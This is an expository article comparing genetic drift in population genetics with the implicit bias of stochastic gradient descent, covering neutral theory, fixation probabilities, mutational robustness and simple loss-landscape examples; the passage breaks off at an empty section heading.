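# Genetic drift and the implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent: how each chooses among equally fit solutions

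## Two processes that must choose among equally good solutions

Genetic drift is random change in how common the variants of a gene are in a population, and it happens because chance affects which individuals leave offspring. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, lowers a measure of error in many small steps, each based on a few examples from the training data. In both processes, many different outcomes can score equally well. Natural selection does not favour either of two gene variants that give their carriers the same prospects of reproduction, and an enormous number of different networks often have the same training error. Yet one variant spreads, and training produces one network. Chance plays a large part in which variant spreads. In training, the optimizer, its noise and the design of the network can all favour some of the equally good solutions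 over others, a preference that machine-learning researchers call an implicit bias. How much the result still depends on chance is an open question.

The comparison between the two arose because people trying to predict what AI training will produce often reason from evolution, which produced human minds. Such arguments are common in debates about AI risk, and how well they hold depends partly on how each process chooses among equally good solutions.

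### Genotype, allele and fitness

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the sequence at a given place in that string. An organism's genotype is the set of variants it carries, at one place or across its whole DNA, and its phenotype is the set of its visible or measurable traits. A genotype's fitness is the expected contribution per carrier to the future population. *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* expresses this as a ratio. If N₀ individuals produce N₁ descendants on average, their fitness is N₁/N₀.

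Fitness is the expected number of offspring, not the actual number, so the frequencies of equally fit alleles can still change. Suppose that 100 individuals carry one allele and 100 carry another, that the population stays at 200, and that every individual can expect one offspring. The next generation might hold 108 carriers of the first allele and 92 of the second. An allele that does not change its carriers' expected number of offspring is called neutral, and the change from 100 carriers to 108 is genetic drift. Blythe and McKane explain in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* that, if no new mutations arrive, such fluctuations eventually eliminate every allele but one. Geneticists then say that the surviving allele has reached fixation.

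One reason so many genotypes are about equally good is the genetic code. Cells read the DNA of a gene in groups of three letters, called codons. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 specify an amino acid, the building block of proteins. There are only 20 amino acids, so each has about three codons on average. If every amino acid in a protein of 100 had three codons, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ DNA sequences would encode that protein. Many sequences of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds into shapes, likewise fold into the same shape, and short RNA sequences are few enough to count. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 17 million possible RNA sequences of length 12 fold into just 57 shapes, an average of roughly 300,000 sequences per shape. The sequences are distributed very unevenly among the shapes. At length 20, 95% of the sequences fold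 into 10% of the shapes.

However, producing the same protein does not guarantee the same fitness. A mutation that changes a gene's DNA sequence but not the amino acid it encodes (a synonymous mutation) can still alter how long the cell's working copies of the gene last and how efficiently the cell translates them. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review the experiments on synonymous mutations and find conflicting results. Work in yeast found that many had strong effects, but other researchers then raised technical doubts about it. Genome editing in human cells supported the older view that such effects are rare. The evidence on mutations in general is firmer, and the review reports that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful.

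Motoo Kimura and a few other geneticists argued from the late 1960s that most molecular differences between species are neutral. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, judges that later data clearly refuted this claim but also put the importance of genetic drift in protein evolution beyond dispute. Variants with exactly equal fitness are therefore less common than the founders of the neutral theory supposed, but variants with nearly equal fitness are plentiful.

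### Weights, loss and stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the probability that the image shows a cat. The training loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. One can picture each setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the training loss as the height of the ground at that point.

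The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, one for each weight: it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small distance the other way,

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the step size. Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step is expensive, so SGD draws a small random batch of examples, the minibatch, works out the gradient of the loss on each example separately (the per-example gradient), and takes the average. The result is right on average. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, note that the minibatch gradient has the full gradient as its mean, and that averaging over B independent examples divides the variance by B.

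The noise in SGD therefore comes from differences between per-example gradients, and it can be correlated across weights. If the slopes for two weights always rise and fall together from one example to the next, so do the random parts of their steps. The starting weights and the order of the data are also random, but a number called the seed fixes both. Anyone who reuses the seed can repeat the run, at least on the same machine and software.

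Many weight settings tie mostly because a network can have far more weights than conditions to meet. A network with one numerical output that must match 1,000 training examples has to satisfy 1,000 conditions. If it has a million weights, there are 999,000 more unknowns than conditions, and the solutions, if any exist, ordinarily form a vast continuous surface rather than an isolated point. A minimum-loss manifold is a connected set of weight settings that all reach the same lowest training loss. An unconstrained direction is a direction in weight space along which the training loss does not change. Some unconstrained directions exist because there are too few data, and others because of how the network is built. Two cases with only two weights each show both.

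### Two small examples

In example A, a network takes two inputs, multiplies the first by w1 and the second by w2, and adds the results. It has a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a desired output of 5. The squared error is (w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², which is zero whenever

w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

On a graph with w1 on the horizontal axis and w2 on the vertical axis, the solutions form a straight line through (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The line crosses the vertical axis at 2.5 and continues past both axes. Adding 2 to w1 and subtracting 1 from w2 gives another point on the line, because the sum w1 + 2w2 stays at 5. This unconstrained direction is the same everywhere on the line. The loss surface is a straight trough with a level floor and sides that are equally steep along its whole length.

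In example B the two weights come one after the other. The network multiplies its input by w1, multiplies the result by w2, and should return the input unchanged. It does so whenever

w1·w2 = 1.

The solutions now form a hyperbola with two separate branches. On one branch both weights are positive. It passes through (1, 1), (2, 1/2) and (10, 1/10), and as one weight grows, the other approaches zero without reaching it. The second branch is its mirror image, with both weights negative. Every path between the branches passes through points of higher loss, so each branch is strictly a separate minimum-loss manifold. The unconstrained direction changes along the curve. It is diagonal at (1, 1) and almost parallel to the w1 axis at (10, 1/10).

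Example B is the smallest case that Arditi and colleagues study in their work on how SGD divides one function between the layers of a network. In their version, each layer passes its input straight on and adds a learned correction, so w1 and w2 each stand for one plus a learned weight. The desired output is the input plus random noise with a variance of one. Training draws fresh examples at every step, so the relevant loss is the average over all possible examples, which is (w1·w2 − 1)² + 1. No setting of the weights can predict the noise, so the lowest possible loss is 1, and every point on the curve w1·w2 = 1 reaches it exactly. With many inputs and outputs, w1 and w2 become matrices, and any invertible matrix followed by its inverse minimizes the loss.

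### Three meanings of "equally fit"

Two networks can be equally good in different senses. In the strictest sense, they compute the same function on every possible input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. All the solutions of example B are equally good in this sense. Which one training produced doesn't matter to someone who only uses the finished network, but it may matter to someone who alters it. Adding 0.1 to w2 at the point (1, 1) makes the network return 1.1 times its input, while adding 0.1 to w2 at (10, 1/10) makes it return twice its input. Rounding the weights to save memory, or training a little further, could therefore have very different effects on two networks that had behaved identically.

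A weaker kind of tie holds only on the training data. In Example A, every point on the line gives 5 for the inputs 1 and 2, but for the inputs 2 and 1 the solutions (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) give 10, 7, 4 and 1. The training example gives no reason to prefer any of these answers. Researchers call this underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on inputs of a new kind, and treats its degree as a sign of how much arbitrary and random factors affect what is learned.

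Such ties can matter a great deal to users, who mostly supply inputs that were not in the training data. The usual safeguard is to test a network on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training, but this does not always help. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that networks and other models with equally strong held-out results can behave very differently in use, and gives cases from medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction, among other fields. A tie that remains after a held-out test is a more serious problem than the one in example A, where a single extra measurement would reveal the difference.

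The loosest kind of tie is in the loss alone, where the outputs differ even on the training data. Because the loss is an average, errors in different places can produce the same value. Suppose two networks predict a measurement for two patients. One is off by 1 for the first patient and exact for the second, and the other is exact for the first and off by 1 for the second. Both have a mean squared error of 0.5, but each patient would prefer the network that is exact for them. With squared error, such ties vanish when the loss reaches zero, since every output then equals its target. Above the lowest loss they are plentiful, because a whole surface of weight settings normally shares any given value. These ties therefore matter for networks that cannot fit their data perfectly or that stop training early. Language models are an example, because the next word of a text is not fully predictable.

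Biology has rough counterparts to all of these. Two DNA sequences that encode the same protein resemble two networks with the same function, if the difference in sequence has no other effect. Two alleles may be equally fit in one environment and unequal in another, much as two networks may agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues report that the spread of mutational effects depends strongly on the environment. And a bird that lays ten eggs, of which a fifth survive, has the same expected number of surviving young as a bird that lays four, of which half survive. Genetic neutrality requires only this last and loosest equality, so carriers of two neutral alleles need not look or behave alike.

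### Two meanings of "drift"

Genetics, physics and machine learning share much of the mathematics of random movement but not the vocabulary, and "drift" has nearly opposite meanings in physics and genetics. Physicists use it for the average, repeatable part of a noisy process's movement, such as the motion of charged particles pushed through a fluid by an electric field, while geneticists use it for the random part. Baxter, Blythe and McKane, in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, point out the conflict and drop the word for the rest of their paper. The physics review *Brownian motion* says genetic drift is "actually no drift at all, but a random walk".

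Writers on machine learning tend to use "drift" as physicists do. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) uses "drift" for deterministic displacement and "diffusion" for random spread, and Arditi and colleagues write that SGD "drifts" along the curve of example B, meaning that it moves in a consistent direction. The word's meaning is not fully settled in the study of evolution either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on genetic drift (2016), biologists and philosophers agree that drift is a chance element in evolution but agree on little else about it.

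It is safest to give each thing its own name. Genetic drift, always in full, is the random change in allele frequencies. Systematic motion is the average, repeatable part of a noisy process's movement. A random walk, or diffusion, is the part that averages to zero and whose spread grows with time. The equation that Baxter and colleagues use for allele frequencies has one term for each kind of movement:

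∂P/∂t = −∂(A·P)/∂x + ∂²(D·P)/∂x².

Here P is the probability distribution of a quantity x at time t. The term with A shifts the distribution systematically, which physicists call "drift". The term with D spreads the distribution out, and in genetics it represents genetic drift.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of movement grow at different rates. Suppose a weight receives a constant push of 0.01 and an independent random kick of typical size 0.1 at every step. After 100 steps, the push has moved it by 1, and the kicks have typically moved it by about 1, because their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the push has moved it by 100 and the kicks by about 10. A preference too weak to notice in a single step can therefore dominate a long run if it keeps the same direction. For a neutral allele in a population without mutation,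 A is zero, and only the random term remains.

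## How a neutral mutation spreads by chance

The standard description of genetic drift is the Wright–Fisher model, which goes back to work by Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright around 1930. It leaves out almost everything about real organisms except the role of chance in which ones leave offspring.

### Drawing one generation from the last

In a simple model, a population stays at N individuals. Each individual has two copies of a gene, one from each parent, so the population holds 2N copies. Each of the 2N copies in the next generation is a duplicate of one picked at random from the current generation, and the same copy can be picked more than once. The old generation then dies. Some of its gene copies will have left several descendants and others none.

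Suppose that a fraction p of the copies are allele A. Every pick yields A with probability p, so the number of A copies in the new generation behaves like the number of heads in 2N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its mean is 2Np and its variance is 2Np(1 − p). Dividing the number by 2N gives the frequency of A, and divides the variance by (2N)²:

variance of the new frequency = 2Np(1 − p)/(2N)² = p(1 − p)/(2N).

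The new frequency is still p on average, so it has no systematic tendency to rise or fall. With 200 copies, half of them A, the typical change in one generation (the standard deviation) is about 7 copies, so the rise from 100 carriers to 108 in the earlier example is ordinary. With 20,000 copies, it is about 71 copies, or 0.35 of a percentage point. Each generation starts from the frequency the last one reached, and nothing pulls it back to its original value.

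The variance is zero when p is 0, because no pick can yield the allele, and when p is 1, because every pick must. The random walk therefore stops once the allele is lost or fixed. A new mutation starts very close to p = 0. In a population of two individuals, it is one copy out of four, and all four picks miss it with probability (3/4)⁴, or 32%. It has a 42% chance of leaving exactly one copy, 21% of leaving two, 5% of leaving three and 0.4% of becoming fixed immediately. In a large population, a new neutral mutation has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

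Drift removes variation slowly in large populations. With probability 1/(2N), two copies of a gene picked at random come from the same parental copy and are therefore identical. The chance that two random copies differ thus falls by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation. With N = 10,000, that chance takes almost 14,000 generations to halve.

### From the chance of fixation to the rate of substitution

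If a very large number of separate populations all start with allele A at frequency p, the frequency wanders in each of them, but the average over all the populations stays at p. Eventually A is fixed (frequency 1) in some populations and lost (frequency 0) in the rest. Since the average is still p, A must be fixed in a fraction p of the populations. A neutral allele's probability of fixation is therefore its starting frequency. A new mutation is one copy among 2N, so its probability of fixation is 1/(2N).

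Tracing ancestry gives the same answer. Eventually, all copies of the gene will descend from a single copy that exists today. If no copy has an advantage, each of the 2N copies is equally likely to be that ancestor. Only one carries the new mutation, so its chance of fixation is 1/(2N). With N = 10,000, 19,999 of every 20,000 new neutral mutations vanish. The rest take about 4N generations on average to reach fixation, or 40,000 in this case.

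Geneticists call the complete replacement of one variant by a new one a substitution. Let μ be the probability that a gene copy acquires a new neutral mutation in one generation. The population as a whole then acquires 2Nμ new neutral mutations per generation, and the rate of substitution is

2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ.

The population size cancels out of the substitution rate. If μ is one in a million, a population of 10,000 produces a new neutral mutation every 50 generations, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to the whole population. A population of a million produces two per generation, each with a 1 in 2 million chance. Both populations average one substitution per million generations, although the larger one has many more variants rising or falling in frequency at any time. Kimura published this result in 1968, and it is the basis of the molecular clock, the idea that neutral differences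 between two species build up in proportion to the time since they separated.

The rule holds even when selection acts on other genes nearby. *Molecular clock of neutral mutations in a fitness increasing evolutionary process* describes an evolution experiment in which neutral mutations accumulated in various genomes until one genome happened to acquire a beneficial mutation. The beneficial mutation then carried the neutral mutations in the same genome to fixation, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Over a series of such events, neutral mutations reached fixation at the same steady rate at which they arose. The beneficial mutation could have arisen in any genome, so no neutral mutation had better odds in advance.

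### Where selection overtakes chance

Let s, the selection coefficient, be the proportional gain in fitness from each copy of an allele that an individual carries. A harmful allele has a negative s. Kimura's formula gives the probability that a single new copy reaches fixation:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

As s approaches zero, the numerator approaches 2s and the denominator 4Ns, so the formula returns the neutral value of 1/(2N). For N = 10,000 it gives these results:

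| Selection coefficient s | 4Ns | Probability of fixation | Relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.4 | 0.000061 (about 1 in 16,500) | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 0.002 (1 in 500) | 40 |
| −0.001 | −40 | about 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ | about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

An advantage of 0.00001 raises a mutation's probability of fixation by only about a fifth. An advantage of 0.001 raises it fortyfold, but 998 of every 1,000 such mutations are still lost, most of them while they are rare. Selection is much more reliable at keeping harmful mutations out. A mutation with a disadvantage of 0.001 has practically no chance of fixation.

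The product Ns measures the strength of selection relative to drift in the equation for allele frequencies. The selection term, A, is a systematic change of about s·p(1 − p) per generation. The spreading term, D, is half the sampling variance, or p(1 − p)/(4N). The ratio of A to D is 4Ns at every frequency. The random walk dominates when 4Ns lies well between −1 and 1, and selection dominates when it lies far outside that range. In a population of 10,000, 4Ns reaches 1 when s is about 0.000025. A mutation with that advantage is 1.6 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one.

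### Effective population size and nearly neutral mutations

In real populations, unlike in the model, a few individuals may leave most of the offspring, and population size rises and falls. The effective population size, Nₑ, is the size of the Wright–Fisher population in which genetic drift would be as strong as in the real one. A herd of 10 males and 990 females has an effective size of about 40, because half of every generation's genes come from the 10 males. A population of 10,000 that falls to 100 in one generation out of ten has an effective size of about 900. Nₑ replaces N in the term 4Ns, but a new mutation's starting frequency still depends on the actual number of individuals.

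A mutation can therefore be effectively neutral in one species and clearly harmful in another. If s is −0.0001, the mutation is 81% as likely as a neutral one to reach fixation in an ideal population of 1,000. That figure falls to 7% in a population of 10,000, and in a population of 100,000 the mutation almost never reaches fixation. Tomoko Ohta, who worked with Kimura, built the nearly neutral theory on this dependence on population size in the early 1970s. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* notes that she mainly had slightly harmful mutations in mind. Mutations are conventionally called nearly neutral when 4Nₑs is between about −1 and 1, though the cutoffs vary slightly among authors.

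The theory predicts that species with small effective populations should accumulate more slightly harmful changes in their proteins. According to Galtier, extensive data from plants and animals support this prediction, since the ratio of mutations that change an amino acid to mutations that do not is higher in species whose effective populations are probably small. Similarly, regulatory DNA has changed little in rodents, which have large effective populations, but has decayed quickly in primates.

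Neutral theory also predicts that the amount of genetic variation within a species should be proportional to Nₑ, but measured variation differs much less between species than their numbers of individuals do. Geneticists call this Lewontin's paradox. In one group of explanations, which Galtier considers compatible with neutrality, population crashes keep Nₑ far below the number of individuals. Another group involves hitchhiking, in which a beneficial mutation spreads through a population and replaces the variation around it in the genome.

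### What makes the choice random

Three properties make a neutral allele's spread random, and each of them allows a separate test.

The average change in a neutral allele's frequency is zero, whether the allele alters the colour of an eye or the shape of a protein. This is true of how existing alleles spread, but the way new ones arise can be biased, because some mutations occur more often than others and some genotypes tolerate further mutations better.

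The outcome also differs between replicate populations. If ten populations start with two neutral alleles at equal frequencies, the probability that all ten fix the same allele is 1 in 512, so such agreement would be good evidence that something other than chance favored that allele. The evidence is weaker if the allele started out more common, because chance alone will fix an allele that starts at 90% in about nine populations out of ten.

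Finally, the process ends in fixation. This distinguishes genetic drift from other random walks, though not from selection, which can also carry an allele to fixation. A weight that wanders along the level floor of the trough in example A can always return, but a population that has lost an allele can recover it only through a new mutation or migration.

The corresponding tests for a neural network are whether movement along an unconstrained direction is independent of what the weights do, whether runs with different seeds end in different places, and whether one solution ever eliminates the others. A process can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the spread of a beneficial allele in a large population often fails the first two and passes the third.

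### How much molecular evolution is neutral

Shortly before Kimura proposed the neutral theory, biologists had found far more genetic variation than they expected. Early surveys of protein variants, described in *Molecular Population Genetics*, found more than one variant at 43% of the gene locations examined in fruit flies. Most biologists at the time thought that selection caused such variation and nearly all evolutionary change. The neutral theory claims that most differences between species are neutral. According to *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?*, it also holds that nearly all new mutations are neutral or strongly harmful and that selection on neighbouring genes has a negligible effect on neutral alleles.

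In 1968, Kimura argued that genomes change too fast for selection to have caused most of the changes. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated how fast selection can replace alleles, given that each replacement requires carriers of the old allele to die or leave fewer offspring. Kimura scaled the rate of change in three proteins up to the whole genome and found that it far exceeded Haldane's limit. Kern and Hahn (2018), in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, point out that he scaled up to 4 billion DNA letters, when the protein-coding part of even the largest genomes is closer to 30 million. Correcting that number alone removes the conflict. Later calculations also moved Haldane's limit by orders of magnitude, depending on the assumptions. This is a strong objection to Kimura's first argument, but it doesn't show that the neutral theory is wrong.

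The critique's main evidence from living species comes from the McDonald–Kreitman test, which compares two kinds of mutation within and between species. Suppose that the variation within a species includes 20 differences that change an amino acid for every 100 that do not. If all of these are neutral, the fixed differences between species should show the same ratio. If the fixed differences instead include 40 for every 100, selection has presumably fixed the extra 20, so about half of the amino acid substitutions were adaptive. Researchers have found roughly that proportion in fruit flies. In humans the overall estimate is about zero, although Kern and Hahn cite studies that found widespread positive selection in proteins that interact with pathogens. Galtier reports that published estimates across species range from nearly zero to about 90%, partly because of the choice of genes and methods.

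Kern and Hahn also argue from recombination, the shuffling of DNA between paired chromosomes. Where recombination is rare, long stretches of DNA travel together, so selection on one gene removes variation from a wide region around it. Many plant and animal species have less variation in such regions, and Kern and Hahn infer that nearby selection affects almost every position in the genome. They conclude that biologists should reject the neutral theory, although they accept that neutral mutations exist.

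Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, reply that the estimates of adaptive substitution mostly concern protein-coding DNA, which is less than 2% of the human genome. They also dispute the inference from recombination, arguing that too few species have been studied to support a claim about all organisms and that recombination may itself cause mutations, which would produce part of the pattern. Kern and Hahn had cited a test in fruit flies that found no sign of this. Most importantly, selection on neighbouring genes leaves a neutral mutation's probability of fixation unchanged. It reduces the effective population size of the affected region, so more slightly harmful and slightly beneficial mutations become nearly neutral. Hitchhiking therefore counts against the original claim that one can ignore neighbouring genes, but it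 makes chance more important.

Much of the disagreement is about which substitutions to count. Kern and Hahn take the neutral theory to claim that differences between species are due to neutral substitutions rather than adaptation, and that mutation and genetic drift are in balance within species. Jensen and colleagues defend a looser version, in which a large part of the genome evolves under genetic drift, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and beneficial ones are comparatively rare. Half of a fly's amino acid substitutions could be adaptive even if the great majority of all substitutions in its genome are neutral. The evidence so far better supports the looser version for genomes as a whole, but for proteins the answer varies a great deal by species and gene.

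More recently, *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenged the premise that beneficial mutations are rare. It drew on experiments in which researchers made many variants of a gene and measured how each affected growth, mostly in microbes. About 1% of the mutations that changed an amino acid were beneficial. Even this share is significant because, by Kimura's formula, a mutation with an advantage of 0.001 is about 40,000 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one in an ideal population of 10 million. If 1% of mutations had that advantage and the rest were neutral, more than 99% of substitutions would be adaptive. Proteins would then evolve far faster than neutral DNA, but comparisons between species nearly always show them evolving more slowly.

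Song and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to changes in the environment. Many mutations are beneficial in one environment and harmful in others (antagonistic pleiotropy), so an allele that is spreading often becomes harmful before it reaches fixation. The population keeps adapting, but few of its adaptations last. In their computer simulations, the environment changed every 2 to 200 generations, and most of the mutations that reached fixation were neutral. The model therefore contradicts the neutral theory's account of new mutations but is largely consistent with its account of which ones become fixed.

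They tested the idea on yeast, growing 12 replicate populations per treatment for 800 generations in either constant or changing conditions. They used agreement between replicates to tell selection from chance. Each population acquired only about ten substitutions among thousands of genes, so two populations would seldom share a changed gene by chance. They counted a substitution as beneficial if the same gene had changed in at least two of the 12 populations, and a simulation with randomly placed mutations indicated that about 10% of these were false positives. As predicted, beneficial substitutions made up a smaller share of the total in changing conditions. The difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten sets of comparisons taken singly, but it was clearer when they combined the sets.

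In their published reports, the referees raised several doubts. One objected that the growth measurements left out essential genes, in which many mutations are lethal. Song and colleagues answered that fewer than 20% of genes in yeast and in the bacterium *E. coli* are essential, too few to alter the result much, and that stricter criteria for calling a mutation beneficial gave similar results. A doubt that is harder to settle is that laboratory conditions are artificial, and nobody knows how common beneficial mutations are in the wild. The evolutionary biologist Olivier Tenaillon, who signed his report, added that the result depends on how fast the environment changes. If it changes slowly, beneficial mutations have time to reach fixation, and if it changes very fast, they hardly spread at all. The yeast experiment does not show how often natural environments change at a rate between these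 extremes. Song and colleagues based their case against the neutral theory on the growth measurements and did not present the yeast experiment as a test of it.

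## Biases that act on neutral mutations

In the Wright–Fisher model, every new neutral mutation has the same chance of fixation, but the genotypes that neutral evolution produces can still be far from a random sample of the equally fit ones. Some mutations arise more often than others, and some genotypes tolerate mutations better. DNA repair can also bias which allele a parent passes on, and some phenotypes are produced by millions of times as many genotypes as others are.

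### Unequal mutation rates and biased DNA repair

The rate of neutral substitution equals the rate of mutation, so a neutral mutation that arises twice as often also reaches fixation twice as often. In mammals, the letter C mutates roughly ten times as often when a G follows it, because cells attach a chemical tag to many such Cs and a tagged C readily turns into T. In most organisms, a G or C is also more likely to mutate to A or T than the reverse. If it is twice as likely, DNA that has no effect on fitness will settle at one-third G and C, because one-third of the letters changing at twice the rate balances two-thirds changing at the lower rate. Replicate populations whose genomes started at one-half would all move towards one-third, even though the frequency of each existing neutral allele has no systematic tendency to rise or fall.

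Mutation bias makes it harder to treat agreement between replicates as a sign of selection. In Song and colleagues' yeast experiment, for example, a gene that mutates unusually often could have changed in several populations without any benefit. Mutation bias also contributes to the decay of unused traits, since far more mutations break a working gene than improve it.

Biased gene conversion affects alleles that already exist. When an organism makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA, and a strand from one chromosome can end up opposite a strand from the other. If the strands carry different alleles, their letters do not match, and the cell replaces one of them. In many species it keeps G or C more often than A or T. A parent with one allele of each type then passes on the G or C allele slightly more than half the time. If that fraction is (1 + b)/2, the allele's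 frequency rises on average by b·p(1 − p) per generation. The selection term in the previous section was s·p(1 − p), so b can replace s in Kimura's formula.

With N = 10,000 and b = 0.00002, a mutation from A or T to G or C is about 1.45 times as likely to reach fixation as an unbiased one, and a mutation in the other direction is 0.65 times as likely. This more than cancels the twofold mutation bias in the example above, and the neutral DNA settles at about 53% G and C instead of 33%. Biased gene conversion does this without changing any individual's expected number of offspring, so it is an exception to the rule that a neutral allele's average change in frequency is zero. If b is larger than the harm, the bias can even push a slightly harmful mutation towards fixation, and researchers who infer selection from substitution rates may mistake it for a beneficial one.

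### Why large populations gather at robust genotypes

Two genotypes can produce the same number of offspring but differ in how many of their mutant offspring are viable. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen worked out how this difference affects a population on a neutral network (unrelated to neural networks). A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations, so a lineage can move from any one to any other without losing fitness. In their model, every genotype outside the network is much less fit.

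In an example network of five genotypes, one genotype, the hub, is a single mutation away from each of the other four, which have no other neutral neighbours. In a very large population, a third of the individuals end up at the hub and a sixth at each of the others, whereas an even split would put a fifth at each genotype. The hub has a larger share because mutants arrive at it from four genotypes and at each of the others from only one, and because fewer of the hub's own mutants die.

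These shares follow from a simple balance. Let Pᵢ be the share of the population at genotype i, and let d be the number of neutral neighbours that the average individual has. Then

d·Pᵢ = the sum of Pⱼ over all neutral neighbours j of i.

Consider a neutral network in which a hub genotype has four neutral neighbours, and each of those has only the hub as a neighbour. In the final distribution, the hub holds 1/3 of the population and each of the others holds 1/6. The average individual therefore has 2 neutral neighbours, although the average genotype has only 1.6. If d is the average individual's number of neutral neighbours, then d times each genotype's share of the population equals the sum of its neighbours' shares. At the hub, 2 × 1/3 equals 4 × 1/6, and at each of the others, 2 × 1/6 equals 1/3. For any neutral network, d is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a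 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. The mutation rate does not appear in the equation, so in a large enough population the final distribution depends only on how the network is connected.

This bias disappears in a small population. Let μ now be the probability that a genome mutates when an individual reproduces. If Nμ is far below 1, mutations are so rare that nearly all individuals share one genotype. A mutant outside the network soon dies out, while a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. A step from the hub to a neighbour is as likely as the step back, so over a long period the population spends equal time at all five genotypes. The population gathers at robust genotypes only if Nμ is well above 1, when many genotypes are present at once and the robust ones can outgrow the rest.

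Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory in simulations of RNA molecules 18 letters long that had to fold into one particular shape. They listed all 51,028 sequences in one neutral network for that shape. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, of which between 1 and 24 were neutral, with an average of 12.0. The network's largest eigenvalue was about 15.7, and populations of 10,000 reached that average number of neutral neighbours whether they started from a sequence with 5 or one with 24. The population average depended on population size and mutation rate only through their product. It stayed near 12.0 when the product was below 1 and levelled off at 15.7 only when the product reached about 500. Large populations therefore had 31% more neutral neighbours than they would if spread evenly over the network.

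The effect needs such large populations because the advantage of robustness is smaller than the mutation rate. In this network, moving from 12.0 to 15.7 neutral neighbours out of 54 saves about 7% of mutant offspring. If one copy in 100,000 mutates, the advantage is 0.0000007, which is too small to overcome genetic drift in a population of 10,000. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the same reasoning to proteins. Its estimate of the largest eigenvalue is 51% of the possible connections, again above the average for the network.

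### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, robustness can outweigh a large difference in the speed of reproduction. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives an example with two strains. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A and one in five in strain B, and all the others are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring are viable and 60% of B's. If A also reproduces 1.5 times as fast, it easily outcompetes B. But if almost every offspring carries a mutation, about 10% of A's offspring survive and 20% of B's, so B wins despite reproducing more slowly. With these numbers, B wins when more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation.

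An experiment published in 2001 tested this in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited resources. The researchers let each of 40 already evolved strains evolve for another 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in mutation rate, which was four times as high in one as in the other. The strains from the low-mutation environment tended to copy themselves faster. From the 40 resulting pairs, the researchers picked the 12 with the largest differences in speed. The faster strain was at least 50% faster in every pair and more than ten times as fast in two. The researchers then made the members of each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster strain won at low rates, and the slower strain drove it to extinction at high rates.

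The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". On a map of genotypes with fitness as height, the slower strains occupied lower but broader peaks, where mutations reduce fitness less. Choosing the 12 most unequal pairs made the test harder for the robust strains, so the result is good evidence that the effect exists in these programs, but it does not establish how often mutation rates in nature are high enough to produce it. In the one pair whose fitness curves Wilke and Adami plot, the slower strain took the lead at a mutation rate of about 1.25. RNA viruses, with rates of around one mutation per genome per generation, are among the most likely natural candidates.

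The evidence that selection favors robustness in viruses was weak when Wilke and Adami reviewed it. In the most often cited study, one strain of a livestock virus took over when it began as a tenth of the population but not when it began as a thousandth. Robustness could explain this, but so could genetic drift or an advantage that depends on how common a strain is. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* later reported the effect in viruses exposed to chemicals that raise their mutation rate. Other simulations found the opposite. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat populations on flat peaks in every contest but one, although both copied equally fast. The flat populations also carried many more parasites, which may have harmed them more than their robustness helped.

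Researchers also dispute whether robustness is a bias or part of fitness. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, a paper on viral evolution theory, argues that it is part of fitness, because natural selection always favours the fittest and at high mutation rates the fittest genotype may be the most robust. This is right if fitness counts descendants over many generations. If it counts only the next generation's offspring, genotypes on a neutral network are equally fit, yet the population still concentrates on some of them. The same question of definition arises when an optimizer favours some solutions over others of equal loss.

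### The arrival of the frequent

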